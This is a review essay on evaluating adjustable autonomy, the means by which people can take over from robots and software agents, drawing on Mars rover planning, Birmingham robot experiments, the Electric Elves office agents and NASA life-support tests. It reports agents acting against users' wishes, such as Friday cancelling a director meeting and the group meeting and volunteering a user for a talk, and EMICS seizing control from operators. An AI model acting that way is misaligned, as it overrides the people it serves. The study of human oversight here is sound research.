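# How to evaluate adjustable autonomy meant for situations its designers did not anticipate

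## What adjustable autonomy is for, and why that makes it hard to evaluate

A system has adjustable autonomy if its share of decision-making can change while it runs. A robot with adjustable autonomy may work alone for hours, leave one decision to a person, and then carry on. Designers of ordinary automated machines settle this division of labour in advance, or offer a single switch between automatic and manual. Engineers were interested in more flexible systems as early as the 1970s, and from the late 1990s the idea spread through robotics under many names. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers and found the terms traded control, sliding autonomy, adaptive autonomy and dynamic autonomy, sometimes used with the same meaning and sometimes with no definition.

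An early and unusually concrete definition comes from planning for Mars. In 1998 Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, described how a crew might work alongside rovers and life-support equipment. They defined adjustable autonomy as the ability of a system to move between many levels of autonomy during operation. A human user may make the change, and so may another system or the machine itself. "Level" can refer to four things, which they illustrate with an unmanned rover:

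- How complex the rover's commands are. Looking for layers in a rock demands more autonomy than driving ten metres straight ahead.
- How many of its subsystems the rover controls. It may run its motion and its science equipment, or only one of them.
- When the rover overrides manual control, for instance by refusing a command that would cause harm.
- How long it operates alone, a day or a year.

These four things can vary separately. A rover could drive itself for a month and still obey any order, even one that would tip it over. An evaluator who reports that people did better with "more autonomy" therefore has to say which of the four changed.

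In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) focus instead on the transfer of control, in which a machine hands a decision or task to a person or a person hands it back. In their account, the machine typically starts the transfer, and the fundamental research problem is whether and when it should. This matters in a situation nobody planned for, because a machine that has to ask for help must first detect that it can't handle the situation. A person who can step in uninvited doesn't have to wait for the request.

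A person steps in through a control facility, which is any means of changing what an autonomous system decides or does. The Mars rover would have several. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Earth and return, which is too long for steering from Earth, so a crewmember on Mars would control the rover instead. She would let it cross dull, safe ground alone and take over where the terrain became interesting or treacherous. She might control only the camera and let the rover drive itself. If she drove, the rover's software would still keep her from accidentally draining the batteries.

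Other facilities for adjusting autonomy follow the same pattern. Scerri and Reed, in *Real-time Control of Intelligent Agents*, built one that let a user assign, withdraw or suspend a simulated pilot's tasks in mid-flight. To make an aircraft skip a waypoint, the user marked it as done, and the rest of the mission continued. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight*, adds temporary changes to a threshold and vetoes over single decisions. People using today's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks through other software, approve plans, confirm transactions or interrupt a run. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in its details, and a user who sees every step may miss the step that matters among hundreds.

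### The purpose of the facility and the puzzle of rare use

Dorais and colleagues argue for adjustable autonomy because nobody can predict what a Mars mission will encounter, so people must be able to intervene. A fully autonomous rover would also need software for a great many situations that it will probably never face, and it is simpler to build a system that can call on a human. They count lower development and testing costs among the benefits. Designers who leave the rare situations to the crew no longer have to show that the rover can handle them, but somebody now has to test whether the crew can do so through the adjustable autonomy system. Reed, writing about simulated fighter pilots, also lists helping the system through unforeseen situations among the uses of adjustable autonomy.

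Dorais and colleagues aim to let people intervene as fully as possible while needing to do so as little as possible. Herrmann similarly argues that intervention in workplace AI should be an exception, and that if users have to step in repeatedly, the organisation would do better to replace or reconfigure the system.

A facility that meets this goal goes unused most of the time, but so does one that its operators have forgotten about or cannot use. Suppose an intervention would have improved the outcome on *N* occasions in a year, and operators intervened on a fraction *p* of them. The log will show *Np* useful interventions. If it shows four, *N* could be 4 and *p* could be 1, which means a capable machine and alert operators, or *N* could be 400 and *p* could be 0.01, which means the operators missed 396 chances. Because the log gives only the product, an evaluator who wants to separate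 *N* from *p* has to judge, for every period without an intervention, whether one would have helped.

Reinmund and colleagues quote a good reason to take the gloomy reading seriously, which the human-factors researcher Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over when they must. Good automation can thus lower both *N* and *p*, and either drop makes the log look better. NASA's engineers report that an automated life-support system ran for 73 days with little intervention, which fits either reading.

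Frequent use is ambiguous too. The machine may perform poorly, or people may show what Herrmann calls under-trust, where they trust a system less than its reliability warrants and waste effort controlling it. They may also be curious. In one of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator who has a spare pump ready ignores a warning to replace the current one because she wants to see whether the prediction is accurate.

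### Three grades of unforeseen situation

An unforeseen situation is one the designers did not have in mind when they built the system. It helps to sort such situations into three grades by how far anyone could have prepared for them.

In the mildest grade, *unknown timing*, the designers have foreseen the event but don't know when it will happen. The rover's engineers know that a motor will fail one day, and they have a procedure ready. *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (Paries and Somvang, 2017), a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident, describes this as ignorance of when and gives earthquakes as an example.

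A *new combination* is a set of familiar elements that nobody had put together before, such as a dusty camera, a weak battery and a lost radio link in the same hour. Engineers can list the elements, but listing the combinations soon becomes impractical, since twenty known faults already make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Dekker argues in *From threat and error management to resilience* that trainers cannot prepare airline crews for every combination of problems, yet need some confidence that crews will cope with problems nobody can yet name. The closest match in the safety literature is Ron Westrum's "irregular threat". Hollnagel (2008), in *From regular threats to unexampled events*, summarises it as a one-off event that people can imagine, but of a kind too numerous and varied for a standard response to be practicable. His example is Apollo 13, the Moon mission that nearly ended in disaster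 in 1970.

An event is of an *unlisted kind* if nobody has listed it in any form. Paries and Somvang mention mad cow disease, which was not in anyone's model of the world when it appeared. Hollnagel puts Chernobyl in Westrum's corresponding category, the unexampled event. People facing such an event have to revise their picture of how things work before they can choose a response, and they will have had no warning from monitoring, because nobody knew what to monitor.

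The degree to which a situation was anticipated seems to matter a great deal for how well people cope. Paries and Somvang cite a NASA review of voluntary reports from flight crews, in which crews handled over 86 percent of emergencies well when a checklist existed, but only about 7 percent when none did. They conclude that the lack of anticipation disrupts people far more than the severity of the threat. The gap is very large, but it does not quite establish that conclusion, since emergencies without a checklist may also be harder in themselves and crews chose what to report.

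The grade also depends on who is trying to foresee the event. Westrum's prime example of an unexampled event is the attack of September 11, 2001. *Out of sight but still in mind* (Derbyshire and Aven, 2024) places the same attack among events that should not have come as a surprise. Both can be right if different people knew different things. *Innovation in the realm of the unforeseen* allows for this because it defines the unforeseen relative to the individual, group or community that experiences and handles the event.

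Designers, operators and evaluators of a control facility can each fail to foresee a situation, with different consequences. If designers miss it, the machine will have no provision for it, and the control facility may not either. For example, a crewmember who needs only the camera cannot control it separately if the designers offered control of the whole rover or nothing. Operators who miss a situation have no rehearsed response. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) describe operators of power plants and similar systems who must use their understanding of the system to improvise during faults, because the normal procedures no longer apply. Evaluators who miss a situation leave it out of the test, but the results still look complete. The three groups may miss different situations. An experienced operator, for instance, may well expect a fault that the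 designers never considered.

### The argument from the written scenario

The obvious way to evaluate a control facility is a controlled experiment, a test that compares conditions differing only in the factor under study. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), researchers compared control modes in a partially automated car, measuring how drivers behaved and how they perceived their control. An experiment of this sort can show which facility works better in the situations that it contains. The trouble is with the situations that it cannot contain:

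1. The facility is meant for situations that the designers did not foresee.
2. A controlled experiment tests the facility only in the scenarios that it includes.
3. Somebody has to write each scenario beforehand.
4. Whoever writes a scenario has foreseen it.
5. So no scenario in the experiment is a situation that everybody failed to foresee, and if the designers wrote the scenarios, none is a situation that they failed to foresee.

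If that is right, no controlled experiment can fully test adjustable autonomy for its main purpose. How far this argument holds depends on the grade of situation.

The argument has little force when only the timing of a failure is unknown. The designers knew that motors fail, so step 1 barely applies, and the writer's foresight in step 4 does no harm. Operators struggle because they do not know when the failure will happen. An evaluator can reproduce that by keeping the timing secret, although how much a hidden event surprises people is an empirical question.

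Step 4 is the weak step for new combinations. An evaluator can list twenty faults and have a computer draw three at random. The evaluator has foreseen the faults and the rule for combining them, but may never have imagined the resulting scenario. This method still cannot produce a fault that isn't on the list.

Every step of the argument holds for kinds of event that nobody has listed, because once somebody writes an event into a scenario, it is on somebody's list. Derbyshire and Aven make a parallel point about risk assessments: an assessment reflects what its assessors know and directs attention there, so anything else can still come as a surprise.

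The argument is strongest when the designers write their own tests, because the people who left a gap in the system also choose what to look for, although they may think of something new after the system is finished. If outsiders write the tests, the tests are less likely to miss the same situations as the design. DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, set up a programme called SAIL-ON in which teams build software that generates novel situations and AI systems have to respond to them. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes one such generator, which introduces novelties into games such as Monopoly and poker. Other organisations usually build the playing agents, which must react at once and may not go offline to retrain. The programme tests machines that adapt by themselves, but outsiders could generate novel situations in the same way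 to test people using a control facility.

Under that arrangement, a scenario can be entirely new to the designers, even in the unlisted grade, but it is never new to everyone, because somebody wrote the generator. That objection is much weaker than the original one and may not matter, since adjustable autonomy is meant for situations its designers missed, not ones that everyone missed. A doubt about sampling remains, because the surprises an outsider invents may not resemble the ones that occur on Mars.

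Researchers call this a question of external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the test that produced it. It arises even with ordinary scenarios. Participants in *Give Me a Choice* (2024) oversaw simulated drones through ten scenarios, all of which became critical, whereas real overseers watch for long periods and ideally see few emergencies. Some AI researchers test models in real settings for the same reason, since a high benchmark score may not mean that a model can do the job. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes such tests, for instance having an agent build and publish a phone app.

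An ablation removes one part of a system to see what is lost. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) removed the human-override interface from a framework for controlling robots. The framework blocked every unapproved high-risk request with the interface in place and none without it. This confirms that the interface works and that no other part of the framework blocks these requests. The study did not test whether people would approve the right requests, because it simulated approvals at random and left human judgement to later work.

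There are four main views on how to evaluate this kind of adjustable autonomy. The first is that controlled experiments can show whether a facility works, provided that the scenarios are good enough. The second is that only real use can show this. The third is that evaluators should test the design guidelines behind a facility rather than the finished facility. These guidelines are general rules such as "show what the machine will do next", and evaluators remove them one at a time to see what each contributes. The fourth is that no single kind of evidence is enough, so evaluators should combine several in an assurance argument, a written case that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims and ties each of them to evidence.

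## The view that controlled experiments can answer the question

Unlike someone reading a log of real use, an evaluator running a controlled experiment creates the problems herself, so she knows when operators had reason to intervene. She can also give people the same problems with and without adjustable autonomy. If the robot, task and training are otherwise the same, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the adjustable autonomy. Real operation rarely allows this comparison, because a crew that has taken control of its rover cannot go back and see what would have happened if it had left the rover alone.

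A defender of experiments can reply to the argument from the written scenario that an evaluator need not foresee the event, only its effects on the machine and the person. Dust on a lens, a radioactive room and a loose cable may all give the robot bad sensor readings, and so may an event that nobody has listed. An operator who sees the robot faltering can take the joystick without knowing the cause. Similarly, a radio call and an injured colleague both distract the operator. On this view, an evaluator who corrupts the sensor data and distracts the operator tests the response to many causes at once. This reply assumes that most unlisted events cause problems in ways that somebody has listed.

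### Noise for the robot, puzzles for the operator

A group at the University of Birmingham has run a series of experiments on degraded conditions of this kind. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, recruited 24 people, of whom 23 gave usable data, to take a simulated robot through a maze and back. They saw only a camera picture and a map. Each person completed the course in three ways:

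- In *remote driving*, they steered with a joystick throughout.
- In *autonomy*, they clicked on a destination and the robot found its own way. They could use the joystick only if the robot got stuck and the experimenter told them to.
- In *operator-switched control*, they could change between the other two modes at any moment by pressing a button.

In one part of the maze, the software added random noise to the robot's laser scanner, which disrupted its navigation. In another part, the operator had to judge whether the two three-dimensional shapes on each of ten cards were the same object rotated or mirror images. The researchers told operators to give the cards priority over driving. The noise and the cards each came once on the way out and once on the way back, never at the same time.

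| Mean per run (lower is better) | Remote driving | Autonomy | Operator-switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Score: time plus 10 seconds per collision | 453.9 | 490.0 | 419.2 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Operator-switched control scored significantly better than either of the other modes. Its lead over remote driving is about 35 points, of which 19 come from collisions, so more than half of the lead depends on the choice of a ten-second penalty per collision. The lead in time alone is 16 seconds, or just under 4 percent, though that is also significant.

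The result could have been different, even though switched control offers everything the other two modes offer. An operator who switched at the wrong moments, or forgot to switch, would have lost time. Choosing also took effort, and people found switched control harder work than autonomy, although many liked it best and some called it "more fun". The experiment shows that people with this training could judge fairly well whether they or the robot should be driving.

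### When the machine can take control too

An operator who is absorbed in a puzzle may be too busy to notice that the robot needs help. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, therefore let the machine switch modes as well. Their software, called EMICS, works in four steps:

1. A route planner with a clean map calculates how fast the robot ought to be moving towards its goal.
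2. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed. The difference is the error, *e*.
3. It smooths the error, so that a brief hesitation counts for little: new *E* = 0.06 × *e* + 0.94 × old *E*.
4. If *E* is large and the robot is not reversing, the software transfers control from the person to the autonomous navigation, or the other way round.

The researchers first tried a fixed threshold of 0.07 metres per second. The error cannot exceed 0.1, so a robot that stopped completely would cross the threshold after about twenty readings. In a pilot test, this version switched far too often. They replaced the threshold with overlapping grades of small, medium and large error. They also added the exception for reversing, because a driver who backs up is probably getting out of a corner.

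To test EMICS, they invited the people from the 2016 experiment back to the same maze seven months later, and 16 came. These 16 took an average of 374.2 seconds to finish the course when both the operator and the software could switch, and 392.3 seconds when only the software could. In 2016, when only the operator could switch, they had averaged 418.5 seconds. They also reported less workload with EMICS.

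The 44-second gain is less impressive given how rarely EMICS switched. When both the person and EMICS could switch, there were 13.6 switches per run, of which EMICS made only 1.3, and for four of the 16 people it made none. It may have helped without acting, since most participants said informally that they trusted it to take over if they neglected the robot. But they had also driven this maze several times before, and the comparison condition always came first. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that learning may have affected the comparison. They point out that people who could not switch at all still did better than in 2016, so learning *when to switch* cannot explain that improvement. It could still have come from learning the route or how to handle the robot.

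The next test took place in a university building, with a real robot and 12 people, eight of them from the earlier experiment. The robot had to visit three search areas along a corridor. In each area, the operator looked for a hazard sign and a victim, represented by a toy meerkat if alive or a teddy bear if dead, and afterwards sketched the findings on a floor plan. In one doorway, the researchers put a box that was not on the robot's map. The building also caused problems that the researchers had not set up. Shiny surfaces deflected the laser, and weak WiFi in one office delayed both the commands and the picture.

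Operator-switched control was again faster than remote driving, averaging 327.9 seconds compared with 366.3. When EMICS could switch too, the average was 349.5 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either. Switches rose from about 9 per run to 15, of which EMICS made 3.4.

Chiou and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call a conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. EMICS had no information about this new goal, measured a lack of progress towards the old one, and switched the robot to autonomy. The operators switched it back. Participants complained that they could not drive freely. Runs with more switches by EMICS also took longer (a correlation of 0.68). The conflict could explain this, but so could EMICS switching more often for drivers who were already struggling.

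The researchers had arranged the rooms so that nobody needed to explore, but people explored anyway and exposed a fault in the facility that the simulated maze had not revealed. This is probably the best evidence in the series that an experiment can produce events its designers did not plan. Even an evaluator who prepares every problem in advance may not foresee how participants will respond, but only if the task leaves them some freedom.

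### How much practice is the right amount?

In the 2016 experiment, participants had to complete a training course in all three modes, without collisions and with both difficulties present, before starting the timed runs. Otherwise, differences in skill would have blurred the comparison. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, examined how effective such training is. After training for 20 to 25 minutes and passing a test, twenty people drove a simulated search-and-rescue course five times. Ten did all the mode switching themselves, and the other ten used EMICS, which could also switch modes.

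The participants kept improving between the first run and the fifth, with the average time falling from 290.8 to 280.1 seconds in the operator-switched group and from 291.5 to 281.6 in the EMICS group. An experienced experimenter needed 273 and 272 seconds, so the participants still had room to improve after about an hour and a quarter. The two groups did not differ significantly in time, which makes it more likely that learning produced part of the earlier advantage for EMICS. The improvement of about ten seconds is also substantial compared with the 16 seconds that operator-switched control gained over remote driving in 2016, although the courses were different. The 2016 experiment rotated the order of the three modes to guard against learning effects.

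Chiou and colleagues recommend standardised training and no more than three conditions per experiment. This makes comparisons cleaner, but standardised training raises a problem for any feature that people seldom use. They mention an earlier usability study whose researchers conceded that twenty minutes of training was too little but defended it as realistic, because an operator would train once and then use the system infrequently. Someone who last practised a takeover eight months ago may be much more like that operator than like someone who passed a test this morning. An evaluator could compare recently trained operators with those who have not practised for months.

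The 2023 paper also concedes that its experiment lacked surprise. Each problem occurred once per run at a random time, and participants knew to expect it. This is unknown timing, the mildest of the grades set out earlier. The 2016 maze was even more predictable because the problems stayed in the same places. By the third run, an operator had met each of them four times, not counting training. Researchers who study pilots and drivers have gone further and tried to keep participants from knowing that any problem would occur.

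### Events outside the playbook

An evaluator can also define an unexpected event in terms of the facility itself, as work on an interface called Playbook shows. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes how Playbook lets a person command automated vehicles the way a sports team calls plays. An operator who calls "Overfly target" leaves the software to choose an aircraft, launch it, plan a route and photograph the target. The operator can also give orders one level down, such as "Fly to target", or set each waypoint by hand.

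Miller separates the size of the delegated task from the authority that goes with it. For example, software may need approval before it acts, or it may carry on until the supervisor overrides it. He warns that an override might come too late or make the system unstable, and concludes that this makes experiments with human operators more important. Designers have to watch people use an override to find out whether they can intervene in time.

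In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people used plays, waypoints or both to supervise up to eight simulated robots in RoboFlag, a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. The researchers took the results as initial evidence that delegation-type interfaces work. But the game has fixed rules, so plays designed for it ought to suit it.

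Later Playbook experiments for the US Army studied what the researchers called a non-optimal play environment, where the operator needs the vehicles to do something for which there is no play, or only plays that fit badly. The worry was that people used to calling plays would become complacent, rely on a play that did not fit, or lose their skill at direct control.

Under this definition, the evaluator doesn't have to invent something unimaginable. She can go through the list of plays, find a task that none of them accomplishes, and see whether operators notice and drop down to waypoints. She can also grade the difficulty by how badly the nearest play fits. The people who wrote the plays may well not have foreseen the event in the relevant sense, particularly if an outsider chose it. The method works best for facilities with a finite list of commands. A joystick has no such list, so it is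 harder to say what falls outside its capabilities.

### An office assistant that makes mistakes

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment with 50 real users, whereas some designers of adaptive software assistants have tested them only with simulated users. Each participant played a computer game in which a person and an AI agent sort deliveries in an office. Only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could fetch the labels for them, so they had to cooperate. The person could give the agent a command at any time. The agent might question it once, but then had to obey.

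The researchers compared five versions of the agent, with ten people each. They differed in what the agent did when, for example, it was sorting rubbish and the doorbell rang:

- With no autonomy, it ignored the bell.
- With low autonomy, it asked the person what to do.
- With moderate autonomy, it suggested answering the door and waited for confirmation.
- With high autonomy, it answered the door and told the person.
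- The adaptive version moved between these levels according to rules. It would fetch a label unasked if it was confident about the colour, for instance, and ask if it was not.

The adaptive agent had the highest average team score (220), followed by the agents with high autonomy (210.9), none (206), moderate (203.3) and low (197.4). The paper concludes that performance was best with the adaptive agent, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The 14-point gap between the adaptive agent and the one with no autonomy is less than half a standard deviation, and an experiment would need roughly a hundred people in each group to detect a gap of that size reliably. Teams with the adaptive or high-autonomy agent did accept significantly more deliveries than the other teams.

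The records of what people did are more informative than the scores. The researchers designed the agent to make mistakes, and it sometimes brought a label of the wrong colour. Only three people threw such labels away. The others overruled the agent or changed their own plans to use the label, so the agent's mistakes barely affected the total. Such a score can hide both the agent's errors and the value of being able to correct them. An evaluator who wants to know what a control facility contributes should therefore count the errors and record what people did about each one.

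People given a chance to decide often did not use it. They responded to only 27 percent of the low-autonomy agent's questions (598 of 2,181), and many said they had missed messages while busy with their own work. They accepted about 66 percent of the moderate agent's suggestions and 42 percent of the adaptive agent's. A review of the design on paper would have shown that people could decide, but finding out how often they did required an experiment.

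### Who chooses the troubles?

In most of these experiments, the people who built the facility also chose what would go wrong, which could make the results look better than they should. In the 2016 maze, sensor noise spoiled autonomy but left the joystick usable, while the cards interfered with the joystick but left autonomy usable. The two never coincided, so one good mode was always available, and the button selected it. A problem that spoiled both modes would have been a very different test. EMICS is even designed on the assumption that whoever receives control can correct the problem.

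The development process can tie a facility even more closely to its test. Chiou and colleagues set the parameters of EMICS by replaying the recordings from 2016 and matching the moments when operators had switched. They then tested it in simulation in the same maze, with the same problems and some of the same people. The rules for the adaptive office agent came partly from a pilot study with a slightly different version of the same game. Both are sensible ways to develop a system, but good results in the same setting show only that the tuning worked there.

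Experimental control can also remove the variety that adjustable autonomy is meant to handle. The Birmingham group had used a real robot before 2016 and moved to simulation partly because daylight changed the camera picture and battery charge changed the robot's top speed. These changes made it harder to compare control modes, but they were also small examples of what happens to robots outside the laboratory.

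The best reply is that problems can test a general capacity if they vary enough in kind and severity. An evaluator could introduce noise at random times and at several strengths, from barely noticeable to blinding, sometimes with a distraction. She could withhold some kinds of problems until the designers had finished. If people with adjustable autonomy do better across most of this range, including on the withheld problems, they can probably notice poor performance and shift control whatever the cause. If the advantage disappears at some strength, she has found a limit that a single test would have missed.

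The Birmingham experiments support this reply only in part, because they varied the control mode but did not grade the disturbances. Operator-switched control beat remote driving both in a simulated maze with artificial noise and in a real building with a blocked doorway, stray reflections and poor WiFi. The two sets of disturbances were quite different, and the experimenters did not create all of those in the building, so the results count in favour of a general capacity. However, most of the participants in the building had taken part in the earlier experiment, and all of them had trained in part of the same space.

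EMICS did not pass the same test. It appeared to save 44 seconds in the simulated maze where the researchers had tuned it, but in the building operators were, if anything, slightly faster without it. An evaluator who stopped after the simulation would have recommended EMICS for the building, where it had no demonstrated advantage. The second experiment revealed this because it changed the setting and the task as well as the troubles. Experimenters disagree about how far to change them, and about whether a simplified task can stand in for real work at all.

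## The view that only real use can show whether the facility works

The shiny surfaces and weak WiFi in the Birmingham building were accidents, and people who trust real use would call them the best part of the experiment. A year of ordinary work produces such accidents without anyone having to script them. Parts wear out, colleagues fail to answer, and two small faults coincide in the middle of the night. The operators who face these problems have had months to gain experience or get bored. An evaluator who watches real work also has less reason to worry that invented surprises may not resemble real ones, at least for that workplace.

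People at work may also want a control that the designers never thought of. In an experiment comparing facilities that have already been built, a participant who needs a different one just gets a worse score, whereas in a real workplace she would complain and somebody might build it. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues argue in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that long deployments provide concrete evidence that software is reliable, because engineers can analyse failures, try other designs and document what users experienced. But reliable software can still have a useless override, so the evidence has to include what happened when people tried to change what the machine was doing. Unusually detailed accounts of this exist for two deployments from around 2000, one in an office and one in NASA's laboratories.

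### An assistant that cancelled the wrong meeting

From June to December 2000, ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California heavily used a system called Electric Elves. Each had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, offer its user as a speaker, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user generally knew best but might not reply, and the other attendees sat in the meeting room while Friday waited.

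Scerri and colleagues, who built the agents and also used them, first had Friday learn from its user. For each decision, Friday recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of questions that end in a choice. One tree chose the action, and the other chose whether Friday should act or ask.

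Initial tests were promising. In use, however, Friday sometimes asked its user and then waited indefinitely while colleagues wasted their time. The researchers therefore gave the user five minutes to answer, after which Friday acted alone. That helped, but once the system was running around the clock, it failed in ways that nobody could overlook:

- Friday cancelled one researcher's meeting with the division director, because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
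- Another user's Friday ran out of time on a decision and cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting.
- One meeting moved almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Friday volunteered a user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

With hindsight, a tester could have written any of these scenarios. The third would have been easy to miss, because Friday was applying a learned rule correctly and a single five-minute delay is harmless. The delays became a nuisance only when they piled up and affected other people.

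### Planning who decides, and when

Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday should plan a sequence of transfers of control, which they call a strategy, instead of a single transfer. In their notation, H means that the human decides, A that the agent decides, and D that the agent changes the arrangements to gain time, for instance by delaying the meeting. Under the old rule, H(5)A, Friday asked the human, waited five minutes, and then acted. Under HDHA, it would ask, delay the meeting, ask again, and then act.

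Each strategy has an expected value. If the quality of a decision does not depend on when somebody makes it, the value of asking until time *T* and then acting is

*EU*(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*_H − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − *F*(*T*)] [*Q*_A − *W*(*T*)]

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, and *F*(*T*) is the probability of an answer by *T*. *Q*_H and *Q*_A are the values of the user's decision and Friday's, and *W*(*t*) is the value lost by keeping everyone waiting until *t*. The first term covers cases where the user answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

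The researchers' estimates of response times help explain why a fixed five minutes worked so badly. Users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, and an hour on a handheld device. If a user who has not yet answered is equally likely to do so in every minute, she replies within five minutes 63 percent of the time at her desk, but only 8 percent of the time on a handheld. If her decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 1, a gap as large as Scerri and colleagues expect in some cases, then H(5)A is worth about 6.7 when she is at her desk and 1.7 when she is not, ignoring any harm from waiting. The second figure is so low because Friday nearly always makes the decision. A delay that gives her twenty minutes to answer raises the 1.7 to about 3.6, minus any harm the delay does to the others.

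To pick a strategy for each meeting, the new Friday used a Markov decision process, a standard method of planning when the results of actions are uncertain:

1. The designers list the states that a meeting can be in. A state combines such things as the user's location, the time left before the meeting and whether the user has replied. Friday had 2,800 of them for each meeting.
2. They list the actions available: ask, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce that the user will or will not attend.
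3. They give each possible result of an action a probability, and a reward or a cost.
4. An algorithm finds the action with the highest expected total in each state, counting everything that may follow.

Friday then looks up the best action whenever the state changes. It might ask the user, get no answer, wait while she moves about, and finally delay the meeting by fifteen minutes on its own authority.

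### What seven months of use revealed

The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, counting cancelled regular meetings as delays. Friday usually made at least half of these delays on its own, and people made the rest. The agents also ran seven auctions to find speakers for research meetings. The software settled five, and a person settled the other two, which Scerri and colleagues attribute to exceptional circumstances such as a first-time visitor. In such cases one would want a human to be able to step in.

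Group members exchanged very few emails about late meetings, and none of the four failures recurred after the change of method. This is encouraging, but real use provides only part of the evidence. The new planner assigned an infinite penalty to a fourth delay of the same meeting, so Friday could not have repeated the 50 delays whatever happened in the office.

Use was better at revealing how people adapted. Some users began turning up a minute or two early because they feared Friday would treat them as late and move the meeting. Scerri and colleagues had designed Friday to decide when to hand over control, but other users wanted a say in that decision, so the researchers added a tool for entering constraints. Some people forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Users could also forbid it to act alone in a given situation, or require it to reach a particular state eventually. If a user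 ruled out every action in some state, Friday also had to avoid any action that might lead to that state.

Many of the paper's other results were calculated without involving users. For a small meeting with the user in her office, the model gives a value of 41.9 for asking and then acting, 14.8 for acting at once, and −277 for asking and waiting forever. In randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70 percent of cases. When the researchers varied the penalty for delaying a meeting, Friday planned to ask the user most often at intermediate penalties, because at either extreme the right choice was clear enough for Friday to make alone.

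These calculations describe what the planner does if its estimates are right. One of its assumptions is that a user who answers gives the correct answer, so simulating it could not have shown whether people's interventions were any good. A replay of three recorded auctions falls between simulation and real use. In it, a three-line rule closed the auctions within hours of when the full planner had, and the researchers concluded that they did not need the planner for auctions.

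### Life support, with and without a crew

At NASA's Johnson Space Center in 1997, four people spent 91 days in a sealed habitat. Wheat in a separate chamber produced enough oxygen for one of them, and an incinerator burned their solid waste every four days during parts of the test. From 6 October to 19 December, software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the chambers, an airlock and several tanks. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) reports that engineers in earlier tests had staffed the console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. The new software typically needed six to eight hours a week, plus six for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. A week with two incinerations would have taken about 20 hours.

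Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues (1998) report in *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* that the software handled normal operation and expected anomalies, and that the crew intervened only in exceptional or novel situations. The fuller lists of interventions by crew and engineers are more varied. In *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, Schreckenghost names four kinds of situation that called for manual control: uncontrollable events and novel operations, missing instruments, safety, and tactics that the user preferred. Engineers suspended the automation to calibrate sensors or try out a revised control strategy. They also made sure it did not inject carbon dioxide into the plant chamber while people were inside. People had to respond to surprises too, planting extra crops and adjusting the nutrients by hand when nutrients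 leached away and wheat died. An experimenter who staged only emergencies would have left out much of this work.

The next system turned waste water into drinking water. Microbes removed organic matter, and three further stages removed salts and other impurities. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery report in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (2003) that the software ran unattended for all but three and a half days of a test lasting about nine months (6,684 of 6,768 hours).

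People still tended the system during the test, despite the figure of 98.75 percent. An engineer checked the system remotely every six hours, including on weekends. Hardware failures stopped it about 25 times, and for part of the test staff came in at night to keep tubes from clogging. Readers can learn very little from the percentage alone about how people used the controls.

One of the worst episodes came in spring 2000, before the full system was running, when a failing power supply occasionally reset the computers and stopped the pumps. The microbes could survive only five or six hours without fresh feed water. When a reset came after the last check of the night, at around 11 pm, the staff found the colonies dead in the morning, and growing new ones took two weeks. After further resets, the water team switched off the automatic control and ran everything manually. They kept it off for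 two weeks after the repair, and kept people on watch around the clock until the software detected a failed pump. An hour-long laboratory test would not show how people use a manual fallback after a failure like this.

Faulty data packets caused a different problem about every six weeks. Early on, they crashed part of the software, again after the last check of the night, and the pumps stayed at their last settings. In one case a pump emptied a tank and then pushed air into the filter beds. In another, air got into the reverse-osmosis membranes and ruined them. Bad packets, running pumps and empty rooms are all familiar to engineers, but the combination was new. No override could have helped, because nobody was there to use it. The builders added a timer that put each subsystem into a safe state after five minutes without contact.

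Midway through the test, the engineers in charge of the microbes found that they had to purge individual tubes by hand. This lowered the pressure, and low pressure triggered an automatic shutdown. The builders added a control labelled "Purge By Staff". For twenty minutes after someone pressed it, the software still issued its warning but did not shut anything down.

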